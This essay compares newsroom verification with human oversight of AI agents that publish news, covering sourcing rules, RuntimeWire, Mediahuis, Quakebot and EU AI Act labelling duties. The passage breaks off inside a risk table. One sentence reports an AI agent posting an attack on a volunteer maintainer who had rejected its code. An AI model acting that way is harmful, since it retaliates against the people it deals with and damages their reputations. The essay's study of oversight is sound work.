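# Newsroom verification as a model for human oversight of AI agents that publish

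## How a news story is checked, and what changes when an AI agent publishes it

In journalism, verification means establishing before publication that a claim, quotation, picture or document is what it purports to be. A news organisation divides this work among several people, most of whom can hold a story back, and has other routines for handling mistakes that get published. These practices all developed around people reading one another's work. By 2026 about thirty outlets were using AI systems to pick, write and check news, in some cases with no person reading a story before publication. People in and around the news business disagree about how much of the older practice such systems need.

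### From tip to correction

Suppose a reader emails a local newspaper to say that the council is about to close the town's swimming pool. The email goes to an assigning editor, who, according to the University of Kansas' *What is Copy Editing?*, decides what needs covering, when, and by whom. The editor can reject the tip immediately if it doesn't seem worth a day of a reporter's time.

If the tip isn't rejected, a reporter has to find out whether it is true. She asks for the council paper that proposes the closure, checks that it is the final version, rings the councillor in charge and the swimming club, and gives the council a chance to reply to the claim. Media Helping Media's *The roles of reporters and sub-editors*, a training guide, advises reporters to double-check names, ages and sources before they hand in a story, and to mark what they have verified. If she can't get the paper and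 nobody will confirm the plan, she can drop the story.

Her draft then goes to a desk editor, who did none of the reporting and can ask awkward questions about it, such as who told her the pool loses money and whether that person wants the land. The editor can send the story back for another call, cut a paragraph that rests on one doubtful source, or refuse to run it. These decisions require the editor to know what the reporter knows, so Tech Worker Handbook's *Understanding the Press*, a guide for employees considering talking to journalists, warns whistleblowers that anything they tell a reporter will also reach the reporter's editor.

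The story next goes to the copy desk, whose members British papers call sub-editors. They confirm names, dates, places and quotations, fix the language and write or check the headline. According to The Slot's *What Exactly Is a Copy Editor?*, ordinary copy editors (the rim) in American newsrooms traditionally edit the story, and a senior copy editor (the slot) must then clear both the story and its headline. The slot's approval is a checkpoint, a point in the publishing process that an item cannot pass until someone has made a specified check. According to Vento's *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, the story finally returns to the desk editor before publication.

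Copy editors are valuable partly because they have no stake in the story. Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at The New York Times, told Vento that everyone who now touches a story has a vested interest in it, whereas the copy editor was a disinterested party. Elise De Los Santos, another former copy editor, recalled repeatedly adjusting a headline about the Chicago Cubs' opening day to fit a single column of the Chicago Tribune. Only one person looked at it after her, and it ran with an error for which she had to issue a correction. The error was introduced during editing, after the reporter had finished. To catch such errors, older newsrooms also had a fresh reader check the last version of a story.

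Most stories never go to a lawyer. The swimming pool story would, if the paper planned to report that a named councillor had arranged to sell the site to a friend. The lawyer looks for statements that could lead to a claim for defamation or breach of privacy, or that could prejudice a trial, and asks what evidence the paper could produce in court. Lawyers generally advise, and the editor in charge decides whether to publish, cut or wait.

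After publication the paper can only repair the story. Suppose the council's press office complains that the closing date is wrong. An editor checks the reporter's notes and, if the complaint is right, publishes a notice. A correction fixes an error, a clarification removes an ambiguity and a retraction withdraws the whole item. The editor could instead change the date on the web page without telling anyone, but this silent edit would leave everyone who read the earlier version with the wrong date. A complainant who is not satisfied with the paper's response can turn to a press regulator, where there is one, or to the courts.

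Many news stories skip some of these checks. The New York Times eliminated its copy desk in 2017, and The Texas Tribune laid off all of its copy editors in August 2023, according to Vento. NBC News Digital has five full-time copy editors, and one more at weekends, who read stories after a digital editor has finished with them. A senior member of the team says in NBCU Academy's *Copy Editors Are the Unsung Heroes of the Newsroom* that on some days this is still not enough to read everything. The steps don't always happen in a fixed order, either. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, has told readers that some online stories go back and forth between reporter and editor half a dozen times in a day, and that others begin as a few words on social media. Because a fair amount of human-written news also goes out after one quick reading, anyone who holds an AI system to "newsroom standards"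 has to specify which newsroom they mean.

### Verification and outside fact-checking

The word "fact-checker" covers two jobs. One is verification, which some magazines employ fact-checkers to do before an article appears. They go through it line by line, call the people it quotes and ask the writer for documents, and they can keep a false sentence out of print.

Outside fact-checkers, such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, choose claims that politicians, campaigners or social media users have already made in public. They trace where each claim came from, compare it with the evidence and publish a verdict, but they have no control over the original. A social media platform may attach the verdict to a post or show the post to fewer people, but by then some of the public has seen it. Outside fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what circulates, while a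 newsroom can at least aim to check everything it publishes.

Proposals to "fact-check AI news" can mean either a check inside the publishing process, which can stop an item, or one from outside, which depends on somebody noticing the item first.

### What an autonomous publishing agent does

Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, describes AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. An agent does part of a journalist's job and passes the result to the next agent, whereas a writing assistant helps the journalist with a paragraph. An autonomous publishing agent chooses, writes and publishes material without a person approving each item. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can stop it. EU law calls an operator acting professionally a "deployer".

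*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database that lists only about 30 such outlets worldwide. Most follow a similar sequence of watching feeds, then selecting, drafting, checking, publishing and promoting stories. At AI Pulse (2026), a small technology site with seven agents, a research agent collects news at midnight and a writing agent turns it into articles at one o'clock. Another agent then proofreads the articles, checks facts and adjusts the text for search engines, and a further agent writes posts to advertise them on X.

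Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, has a more elaborate version. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, explained it to Kahn. Every morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter the results. The system selects and writes stories under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers then check each article and block it if they find a problem, and a last agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

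*Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) tested four designs for a news agent. One was modelled on a newsroom and split the work between a researcher, a writer and an editor who could ask for more information or a revision. Each design ran once on the same 50 journalism tasks, from confirming a single claim to investigative research, and nobody intervened during a run. The newsroom design took about 60 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 to 36 seconds for the others. It also had the highest average accuracy, 84.7 per cent against 70.6 to 76.9 per cent, as measured by automated comparison with reference answers. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .066), so the experiment is only weak evidence that an editor agent improves the copy.

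When agents take over these jobs, the titles can stay the same even though one model does all the work. In the experiment by Kraishan and colleagues, the researcher, writer and editor all ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Perlman's disinterested reader was a different person from the writer, with different blind spots, and it is unclear how well a second copy of the same model can fill that role.

The reporting changes too. An agent looking into the swimming pool could find the council paper in seconds if it was online, but would struggle to get the councillor to talk. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, describes at least five AI agents applying for a freelance writing job at his publication. He found that they wrote better than one might expect but were much weaker as reporters, because human sources ignored them. An agent that sources ignore works mainly from what others have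 already published. Like a newsroom that only rewrites other people's stories, it has few ways of finding out whether the first publisher was wrong.

At a minute per story, a person has little time to read each one before publication unless the operator builds in a pause, and the operator has an obvious commercial reason not to.

### Who reads the story, and when

Agents that look alike from the outside can run under quite different human supervision.

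In some organisations, a person approves each story before it is published. The Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis is testing a chain of agents for routine news in which one may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts, and others handle fact-checking and legal review. No reporter works on these stories, but Aspen Digital reports that a human editor reviews the output and makes the final decision. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that Cleveland.com's editor created a job for someone to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. Both are examples of pre-publication review, a check made before the public can see a story. Neither strictly involves an autonomous publishing agent, since a person still approves every story.

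In post-publication review, a person reads the story only after it is published. RuntimeWire, a US technology site whose founder decides in advance what may be published automatically, handles part of its output this way. The reviewer can still fix or remove a bad story, but only after some of the public has seen it.

A story can also be published without any person reading it. Salmeri sets Redazione Zero's rules and safeguards but does not select, review or approve stories before publication, so only another AI system checks a draft before it goes out. He decides whether anyone reads the stories afterwards. For smaller operators, the choice can be a software setting. *AI Content Autopilot*, a plug-in for the website software WordPress, turns items from news feeds into articles and either saves them as drafts for review or publishes them directly.

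The setting an agent works in matters as much as when someone reads its work. An established newsroom already has editors, access to a lawyer, an address for complaints and a reputation to lose. The Norwegian newspaper VG launched VG X, a news app that the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) describes as managed almost entirely by AI. The app drew on VG's own articles and videos, and VG's editors could request changes to it.

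A one-person AI outlet has a publisher but no staff. Salmeri told Kahn that the system makes the decisions and he bears the consequences. This makes clear who is responsible, but it leaves him to do alone, after publication, what a desk editor, a copy editor and a lawyer would have done beforehand.

The remaining setting is a personal agent with a blog or a social media account. Its operator may be a hobbyist who never meant to publish news, and may be anonymous. Such an agent can still do damage. In early 2026, one posted an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, and there was no news desk to contact about the post.

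### Which duties should carry over, and to whom

Applying newsroom verification to autonomous publishing agents means deciding which newsroom duties should carry over and who should hold them. That could be the operator, the company that built the model, the platform that hosts the result, or an employee assigned to monitor the agent. Aspen Digital notes that each newsroom is defining "oversight" for itself, with no industry standard. The choice of person matters because whoever is chosen may be blamed for errors they had no real power to prevent. Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* calls a human in the loop in that position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase it borrows from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

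There are five main views on the matter:

- A person must check every item before it is published, as a desk editor does.
- The amount of checking should depend on the risk, so that a court case gets a human reader and a routine funding announcement may not need one.
- Other AI systems can do the checking, at a speed and volume that people cannot match.
- Publishers should record and show provenance (where a piece of content came from, who made it and how it was changed) so that others can judge it for themselves.
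- A named person or company must correct errors and answer for them, whatever checks came before.

Few people hold only one of these views. Redazione Zero relies on AI verifiers, but it also bans crime and court reporting because of the risk and has a publisher who accepts responsibility. At the Argentine news site Infobae, the head of AI strategy told Aspen Digital that a human editor reviews every draft and that every source is traceable. Both combine several kinds of check but differ over which one must work when the others fail.

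Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much error to tolerate in exchange for news that nobody would otherwise produce. Much of it is about four questions of fact: whether human reviewers catch the errors that AI makes, which checks would stop a hoax that many outlets are already repeating, whether labels and corrections reach the readers who were misled, and whether newsroom duties can bind an agent that operates without a newsroom.

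## The view that a person must check every item before it is published

The simplest of these views is that a person should read each story before the public sees it, and be able to stop it. Applied strictly, this rules out agents that publish autonomously. Several large news organisations hold this view, at least in their written policies.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has continued to require a person to check every item before publication, even as it uses AI for more jobs. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* (2023) required AP journalists to treat the output of these tools as "unvetted source material". A year later AP began experimenting with machine translation of its stories into Spanish. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, each piece had to start with an AP journalist's work, and a journalist would vet the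 translation before publication. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AP allowed AI for tasks including early research, transcription, document summaries and headlines. AP still did not accept AI as a replacement for original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist had to review everything the AI produced.

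Other publishers use looser wording. The BBC's guidance calls for active human editorial oversight of AI, and an editor can oversee a process without reading every item it produces. Schibsted, the Nordic group that owns VG, keeps its editors answerable for what AI produces, yet VG's app, VG X, runs almost entirely on AI. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

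The best argument for the rule is that an editor often can't judge whether a story is true from its text alone. The editor also needs to know who the source is, what she saw, what she wants, and how the person accused responds. A desk editor can ask the reporter how they know what they've written. An AI model will answer the same question, but its answer is more generated text that also needs checking, so somebody eventually has to go back to the source. The check also needs to come before publication, because if a paper wrongly reports that a councillor took a bribe, a correction two days later won't undo the harm done in the meantime. An editor who has read a story can also explain afterwards why it was published.

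Critics of the rule mostly object to the time it takes, which depends on what "check" means. Reading a short article takes a few minutes, but confirming that it is true can take a day.

### How journalists weigh their sources

Reporters roughly rank their evidence. What a reporter saw for herself comes first, such as a chain on the swimming pool's doors, followed by documents, then a witness who gives his name, and last a witness who won't. The order reflects how many people the information passes through between the event and the reader, and how much a source could lose by lying. It is only a default, because a document can be a forgery or an old draft, and a reporter can misunderstand what she sees. An AI agent sees nothing for itself and human sources tend to ignore it, so documents are its best evidence.

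Many newsrooms want two sources because one can be wrong. Newswatch's *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005) found that many American papers required at least one further source to corroborate an anonymous one. The second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If two officials are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same thing only one time in a hundred. But if both heard the story from the same clerk, they are wrong whenever the clerk is, so the second official does not corroborate the first. Reporters therefore ask sources how they know, and count those who got the story from the same place as one source. Five websites that rewrote one news agency report are also one source, which matters a great deal for software that confirms claims by searching the web.

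Unnamed sources need special permission, because readers can't judge them. AP (2024) allows their material on three conditions:

- It is information, not opinion or speculation, and the story can't do without it.
- The source will give it only anonymously.
- The source is reliable and in a position to know it directly.

A reporter must also get a news manager's approval before sending the story to the desk. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, written for American broadcasters, is stricter and reserves confidential sources for stories "of overwhelming public concern". At the San Francisco Chronicle, a metro or business editor could clear an anonymous quote, but a story without attributed sources had to go to a managing editor or someone more senior. Many of the papers in Newswatch's survey required at least one senior editor to know the source's name, and some required an editor to talk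 to the source.

These rules make someone other than the reporter share the secret and the risk. They also cover what the reader learns. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* tells reporters to describe the source as specifically as they can, to give the source's motive where relevant, and to explain how they obtained any leaked document that is central to the story. It also bans quoting social media posts whose real author is unknown. An agent that gathers its news from social media would break this rule constantly unless its operator built it in.

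Anyone a story accuses of something should have a chance to answer before it is published. This right of reply is partly about fairness, but it is also one of the best checks available, since the accused person knows things the reporter doesn't and has every reason to point out a mistake. It works only if the reporter gives them the specific allegation, with names and dates, and enough time to respond.

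The lawyer then considers whether the paper could defend the story in court. An unnamed source who refuses to testify is not much use there, however sure the reporter is of him. Attributing an accusation to someone else gives less protection than people tend to expect. In English law, a paper that repeats someone else's libel is generally as liable as if it had made the accusation itself, with exceptions such as fair reports of court hearings. This is a problem for any publisher, human or automated, that relies on rewriting other outlets' stories.

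Magazines that check every line have the most thorough verification. At The New Yorker, a checker who had no part in the reporting verifies each fact using the writer's notes, recordings and phone numbers, and marks it off on a proof. At the German news weekly Der Spiegel, a documentation department of several dozen people checks articles word by word against archives and reference material.

### A paragraph, claim by claim

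Suppose the reporter on the swimming pool story hands in this paragraph:

> Anne Marsh, who chairs the council's finance committee, met the developer Peter Holt twice in March, before the pool went on sale. The pool lost £410,000 last year. A person familiar with the talks said Marsh had promised Holt the site for £2m, half its value. Marsh declined to comment.

The checker starts with Marsh's job. The council's website shows that she chairs the committee now, but committees change every May, so the checker looks up who was chair in March and finds that it was Marsh. For the two meetings, the reporter has a copy of Marsh's official diary. A diary shows only what someone planned to do, so the checker rings Holt's office, learns that he cancelled the second meeting, and changes "twice" to "once". The sale notice is dated April, so "before the pool went on sale" is true. But the phrase also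 hints at a favour, and the same diary shows that Marsh met two other developers that month. The checker tells the editor that the corrected sentence is accurate but misleading.

The £410,000 comes from the council's accounts and includes £150,000 for a new roof. "Last year" means the financial year. The £2m is "half its value" only on a valuation that assumes permission to build flats. The same surveyor valued the site at £2.2m without that permission.

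The checker then asks who the person familiar with the talks is. He works for a rival bidder and heard about the promise from one of Holt's colleagues. He fails AP's third condition because he has a motive and no direct knowledge. The reporter has no second source. Finally, the checker asks to see the message Marsh declined to answer. In it, the reporter asked for a comment on "the pool sale" and never mentioned a promise.

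After checking, all that remains in the paragraph is that Marsh met three developers, one of them Holt, before the sale, and that the pool cost the council £410,000 in the last financial year, including a new roof. The accusation is gone, at least until the reporter finds someone who was in the room. The original paragraph read well, so an editor who only read it, even carefully, would have had little reason to stop it.

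An AI system with web access could have done some of this work, such as comparing the accounts, the sale notice and the valuation. The checker discovered the cancelled meeting, the source's motive and the inadequate question to Marsh because they could phone people and ask the reporter for her messages. Supporters of human checking can fairly cite those three findings, but their rule has to require this kind of inquiry. A rule that a person must "review" each item may not require it.

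### When the checkers trust the wrong person

Even line-by-line checking is less reliable for material that only one trusted person can vouch for. In December 2018 Der Spiegel revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its star reporters and the winner of several prizes, had been inventing people, scenes and quotations for years. He had written about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and admitted at the time to fabrications in at least 14.

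Relotius often worked alone and abroad, among people who were unlikely to read the magazine. The documentation department could check the population of a town or the date of an election, but it generally relied on Relotius for what people had told him, since its checkers didn't routinely call the people in a story as The New Yorker's do. Some of his inventions were still easy to check. In a 2017 article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota, he described a sign at the edge of town telling Mexicans to keep out, and a cinema still showing *American Sniper* two years after its release. A phone call to the cinema would have exposed the second claim. Two residents later listed the article's falsehoods.

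Juan Moreno, a freelancer who shared a byline with Relotius on a story about a militia at the Mexican border, finally exposed him. Moreno, whose own reputation was at stake, tracked down men whom Relotius claimed to have interviewed, and they said they had never met Relotius. Moreno's editors at first doubted him more than they doubted Relotius. In May 2019, a commission of two Spiegel journalists and an outsider, Brigitte Fehrle, reported that it had found no sign that anyone at the magazine had knowingly helped Relotius, but it criticised editors for responding slowly to the warnings. Der Spiegel introduced random in-depth checks of individual articles and an ombudsman's office to receive suspicions about a colleague's work.

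In November 2014 the American magazine Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which a source, a University of Virginia student identified as Jackie, described a gang rape at a fraternity house. The account was soon discredited, and the police found no evidence to support it. Rolling Stone asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate. Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz reported in April 2015 that reporting, editing and fact-checking had all failed, and the magazine retracted the article.

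The article quoted three friends who met Jackie that night, but the reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had not spoken to them and took the quotations from Jackie. The magazine also had not identified the man who supposedly led the attack. Erdely asked the fraternity to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving it the details, so it had no chance to say that it had held no party that night. The magazine's checker spent hours on the phone with Jackie and wrote on a draft that one friend's quotation came only from Jackie, asking whether anyone could confirm it with him. More senior people decided to leave the quotation as it was, partly because they didn't want to press someone they believed to be a rape victim.

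Columbia's investigators recommended stricter practices for using pseudonyms, corroborating damaging claims, and giving the people accused enough detail to respond. They also reported that Rolling Stone's senior editors saw no need to change their editorial system. The editors had a point, because the existing checks had turned up the right question, but finding a question is of little use if the people in charge can approve a story without resolving it.

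The Relotius case is the closer match for AI. A language model can also produce a vivid scene or a plausible quotation that no public record contradicts, and a checker who relies only on the archive will pass it. AP's rule about unvetted material is a sensible defence, because under it editors don't give AI output the trust that Relotius received. But the rule is hard to keep following. An editor who has approved several hundred sound AI stories may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, much as Relotius's editors came to trust a man who kept winning prizes.

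### The Mediahuis trial

Mediahuis, a Belgian news group with about 25 titles and 2,000 journalists, is trying to keep a human editor's check before publication while a chain of AI agents does almost all the earlier work. Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* that Ana Jakimovska, the company's head of AI strategy, presented the experiment in London in February 2026. The aim is to automate routine "first-line" news so that reporters can spend their time knocking on doors and interviewing people.

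The system starts from a large database of sources, which may include parliaments, news agencies, companies, campaign groups and politicians' social media accounts. Commissioning agents, each set up for a particular publication, pick items that would interest its readers and have some public value. Besides the drafting, legal and fact-checking agents, one agent finds pictures and another follows the public debate about the story and, if opinion looks divided, sends an editor an outline for a possible opinion piece.

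The arrangement suits routine news fairly well. The editor can in principle open the parliamentary paper behind a story, which is easier than getting a reporter to dig out an old notebook. Most first-line items have no secret source to protect. But a politician's post is good evidence only that he posted it, and if the post is false, a faithful summary will repeat the falsehood. The editor also never sees what the commissioning agents passed over. Two other agents have already cleared the article she receives, which may make her less inclined to start again from the documents.

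Jakimovska told the conference that the results were very encouraging, but Tobitt does not report error rates, how many stories editors rejected, or how long each review takes. The trial therefore shows that a large publisher can arrange the work this way, but not whether its editors catch many errors.

### What counts as human review in EU law

European law now has its own answer to how thorough the person must be. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that fact. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of official questions and answers, gives systems already on the market until 2 December. The publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human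 review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. (A separate exemption covers some law enforcement uses.)

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that both conditions must hold. The rule covers small stories as well as big ones. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless both conditions hold.

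The guidelines define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, including at least fact-checking. The alternative is editorial control, where someone such as an editor-in-chief can in practice approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its facts are right and its sources trustworthy. An editor who could intervene but never does would struggle to meet this definition, because it requires control in practice.

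The European Commission also lists what is not enough to qualify for the exemption: a spelling or grammar check, the mere existence of an editorial policy, an automated review, or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. A label warns readers that a machine wrote the text. A publisher can omit it because a person has examined the content in the reader's place, and an editor who clicks "approve" after reading only the headline hasn't done so. The guidelines give the example of an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human gives it a superficial grammar check, which doesn't qualify.

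A chain like Mediahuis's can pass this test only if the person at the end does more than trust the agents before her. The Italian site Redazione Zero, where only AI verifiers check a story before publication, would fail it. Its publisher accepts responsibility, but that meets only one of the two conditions, so on the Commission's reading he would need to label the stories.

If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates a story after the editor has signed it off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated, and any substantive change voids the exemption. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* notes that the guidelines allow routine spelling and grammar corrections. The exemption should therefore survive if an agent fixes a comma after sign-off, but it would be lost if the agent rewrote the opening paragraph to rank higher in search results.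 It is safest for the software to lock the text once the editor approves it, or to send any new version back to her.

Under Article 50(4), a site can lawfully publish AI-generated news that no person has read, as long as it labels the text. The Act therefore supports the strict view only indirectly, by letting publishers omit the label if a person has read the text.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, accompanies the Act and sets out how a publisher can prove that it reviewed a text. The Commission and the European AI Board have recognised the code as a suitable way to show compliance, and publishers who don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Commitment 4, in the code's second section, covers human review by those who publish with AI. Media companies that already answer to editorial standards and to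 a regulator or self-regulatory body may rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories must have a policy for review or editorial control before publication, in proportion to their size and resources. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff assigned to the work. Signatories must also publish contact details for the responsible person, company or post.

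The code by Bontcheva and colleagues awkwardly defines the text that needs a label as text that has had no human review and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would exempt a publisher like Redazione Zero's from labelling simply because he accepts responsibility. But the code does not replace the Act, whose exemption requires human review as well as editorial responsibility.

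A larger weakness is that Commitment 4 expressly doesn't require publishers to document the review of individual stories. That spares small publishers a lot of paperwork and avoids giving the authorities a record of every editorial decision. But it also means there may be nothing like The New Yorker's marked-up proof to show whether an editor spent an hour or four seconds on a story. An authority that suspects rubber-stamping would have to rely on the publisher's policy and staffing. Sometimes that would be enough. If a site with one editor publishes 500 stories in an eight-hour day, she has had less than a minute for each.

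## The view that checks should depend on the risk of each story

If someone must check every story, a newsroom can publish only as much as its staff can check. In the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*, a journalist at the Indian news site Scroll explains that its human-in-the-loop policy restricts AI-generated content to what her colleagues can monitor and verify. Supporters of a risk-based approach argue that checking every story wastes editors' time. They think an editor should spend the day on a story that accuses a councillor of taking a bribe, and let a swimming pool's new opening hours go out unread.

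Newsrooms already sort stories by risk to some extent, since they send only a few to a lawyer. The risk-based view goes further by letting the safest stories run with no human review. Tucson Daily Brief, a local site in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items gathered from news feeds, while a person reviews higher-stakes stories (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*). Its town hall coverage starts with what the founder, Nicholas De Leon, calls a "live AI reporter", and he fact-checks and edits each draft himself. He estimates that the drafts arrive about 90 per cent finished.

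### Earnings reports and earthquakes

Automated news that no person reads before publication is older than language models. *Ghost writers*, an article on AI in newsrooms, recounts that AP began publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2014. Listed companies publish results every quarter, but most are too small to justify a reporter's time. AP's staff had covered about 300 companies a quarter. Using software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research, AP was soon covering about 3,000.

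The software filled in templates. People wrote the sentences in advance, left gaps for the figures, and set rules for choosing between sentences. For example, if a company's earnings per share were higher than analysts had forecast, the software chose a sentence about beating expectations.

From July 2014, AP journalists read every automated story before publication, logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the templates. AP didn't start sending the stories to its customers unread until October. AP's news automation editor, Justin Myers, later estimated that the error rate had fallen from about 7 per cent, when people wrote the reports, to about 1 per cent. Software doesn't mistype a name or swap two digits, and most of the remaining errors came from the data. But because AP was publishing ten times as many reports, the number of wrong ones probably rose slightly,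 from about 21 a quarter to about 30.

In July 2015 an automated AP report said that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since the start of the year, when the value of an investor's holding had more than doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven. A share that doubles in price and is then split into seven trades at two-sevenths of its original price, a fall of 71 per cent. The program's arithmetic was right, but it didn't account for the split. A rule that held any report of a price change above 50 per cent would have sent the story to an editor, who would probably have known that Netflix was having a good year.

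AP's experience is a good argument for publishing template stories unread, but a weaker one for publishing a language model's stories unread. An editor can test every branch of a template, and the same figures always produce the same sentence. A language model can make a mistake in any sentence, even a kind it has got right many times.

The Los Angeles Times had a similar program, Quakebot, which turned earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey into short reports. In March 2014 an earthquake woke its creator, Ken Schwencke, who found a finished story on his computer and published it within about three minutes of the quake.

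On 21 June 2017 Quakebot announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. The earthquake had actually happened in 1925. Researchers had been correcting its location in the historical records, and the Geological Survey's system mistakenly sent out the change as a new alert. The newspaper deleted its automated tweet and explained the error.

A simple check of the data before the program wrote anything would have stopped the story. The check needed to reject any earthquake more than, say, an hour old, and any dated in the future. The alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years ahead, because the system had also got the century wrong. A check that only looked for old earthquakes could have let it through, because a future event has a negative age, which is less than one hour.

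The program could also have looked for a second source. An earthquake of that size near a Californian city produces many reports from the public within minutes, and here there were none. Selecting stories by magnitude did not protect against the error, because a program that picks out large earthquakes as newsworthy will also pick out the most dramatic errors in its data.

### RuntimeWire

RuntimeWire, which its founder Ryan Merket launched on 15 May 2026, extends unattended publishing from fixed templates to technology news of almost any kind. In *How I Built RuntimeWire*, Merket (2026) describes a system of agents that one person runs with a few thousand lines of code. He expects it to out-publish a newsroom but not to out-report one, because he thinks stories that require calling fifteen people still belong to humans.

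Every 30 seconds, a program checks which sources are due for another look. They include news feeds, web pages and lists of accounts on X. If a founder announces something on X in a series of posts, the program collects up to about 50 of them, so that the agents have the context as well as the opening line. A crude text search assigns a likely category, such as funding or products.

An agent that Merket calls the assignment editor then takes up to 25 candidates at a time. It drops anything older than about 48 hours and uses a small, fast language model to remove duplicates and score the rest for newsworthiness. Two other agents act as reporter and copy desk. The system publishes approved stories immediately or queues them for later.

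Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* says that RuntimeWire wrote 71,796 stories in its first 11 weeks and published 1,627 of them, or 2.3 per cent. Merket's account of the system suggests that most of the 71,796 were raw candidates, which the assignment editor dropped before any agent wrote a draft. The low percentage therefore mainly measures how much the system filters out as too old, repetitive or dull to cover, rather than how much copy a checker rejected as wrong.

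Merket reads stories with higher legal risk before publication, and others can go out without his review. He also told Kahn that the system holds a story if the evidence is thin, or if it can't verify an account or attribute a central fact to anyone.

Legal risk is a convenient test because publishers have long experience of what gets them sued. But it measures the danger to the publisher, which can differ greatly from the danger to everyone else. Someone who follows a wrong dosage in a health story may be badly hurt without having much of a legal case against the site. A false accusation against someone who can't afford a lawyer carries less legal risk than the same accusation against a millionaire, though it may do more damage. Redazione Zero, the Italian site where no human reads stories before publication, has rules that track harm more closely. It bans medical advice and dosage information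 as well as crime and court reporting, and it requires that minors never be identifiable.

RuntimeWire's best-known story came from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, where OpenAI staff gave new details of how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket wasn't there, but he told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*) that he had seen a photo on X from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, containing a code that linked to the talk's live captions. He copied the transcript and gave it to his agents, which compared it with official material and earlier records of the incident. Merket decided that it was news. The first version appeared about six minutes after he submitted the transcript, and more than three hours before the story from Wired, which had a journalist in the room. "I was moving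 really fast," he told Wired's Kate Knibbs (quoted in Roush, 2026, *When an AI news site breaks a story*).

The story is better evidence for the speed of AI agents than for their judgement. Merket found the source and made the main editorial decision, and the agents worked from what a company's own employees were saying about it in public. That made the story fairly safe to publish quickly. The main danger was probably the captions, since transcription software can make serious mistakes. *Ghost writers* reports that National Public Radio tweeted about the explosion of Elon Musk's "massive space sex rocket" after software misheard "SpaceX".

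It is also unlikely that anyone read the story closely before it appeared. Ingram puts the article at about 1,500 words, which most people would need around six minutes to read. Unless the first version was much shorter, Merket can't have checked it line by line in the time available.

RuntimeWire has given readers the impression of more human supervision than some of its stories received. In the ethics section of its website, it stated that an editor signs off and that the process "starts and ends with people". In an email to journalists, Merket described the site as having "a human editor making the final call". Knibbs reported in Wired in August 2026 that some stories go out unread. Salkever, who admires the site, also writes in *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* that many of its articles had no human intervention. He cites RuntimeWire's own figure that Merket made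 the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten stories over a recent month. If the same share held for the first 11 weeks, about 650 of the 1,627 articles went out without his final decision.

A reader who sees "an editor signs off" will reasonably assume that an editor has read the article, though Merket could argue that the process ends with him because he wrote the rules and answers for every story. His byline appears both on stories he reads and on those he doesn't, so readers can't tell them apart. A newsroom that checks stories according to risk can fairly easily fix this by stating on each story whether a person read it before publication.

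By August RuntimeWire had issued three corrections, about one for every 540 articles, though that count leaves out any errors nobody noticed. Merket had also withdrawn some accurate stories as favours. In a larger newsroom, a reporter or another editor could have objected. Sorting stories by the risk of error doesn't prevent such withdrawals, because the stories weren't wrong.

### Putting numbers on the risk

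An operator who wants to sort stories by harm, and not just by the chance of a lawsuit, can estimate three things and multiply them:

> expected harm = chance of a serious error × severity × reach before correction

Severity here means the harm to each person who reads the false version, on any scale the operator uses consistently. Reach is the number of people who read it before a correction appears. The numbers below are invented, except the error rate for earnings briefs, which is close to AP's.

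| Story | Chance of serious error | Severity per reader | Readers before correction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings brief on a small company | 1 in 100 | 1 | 500 | 5 |
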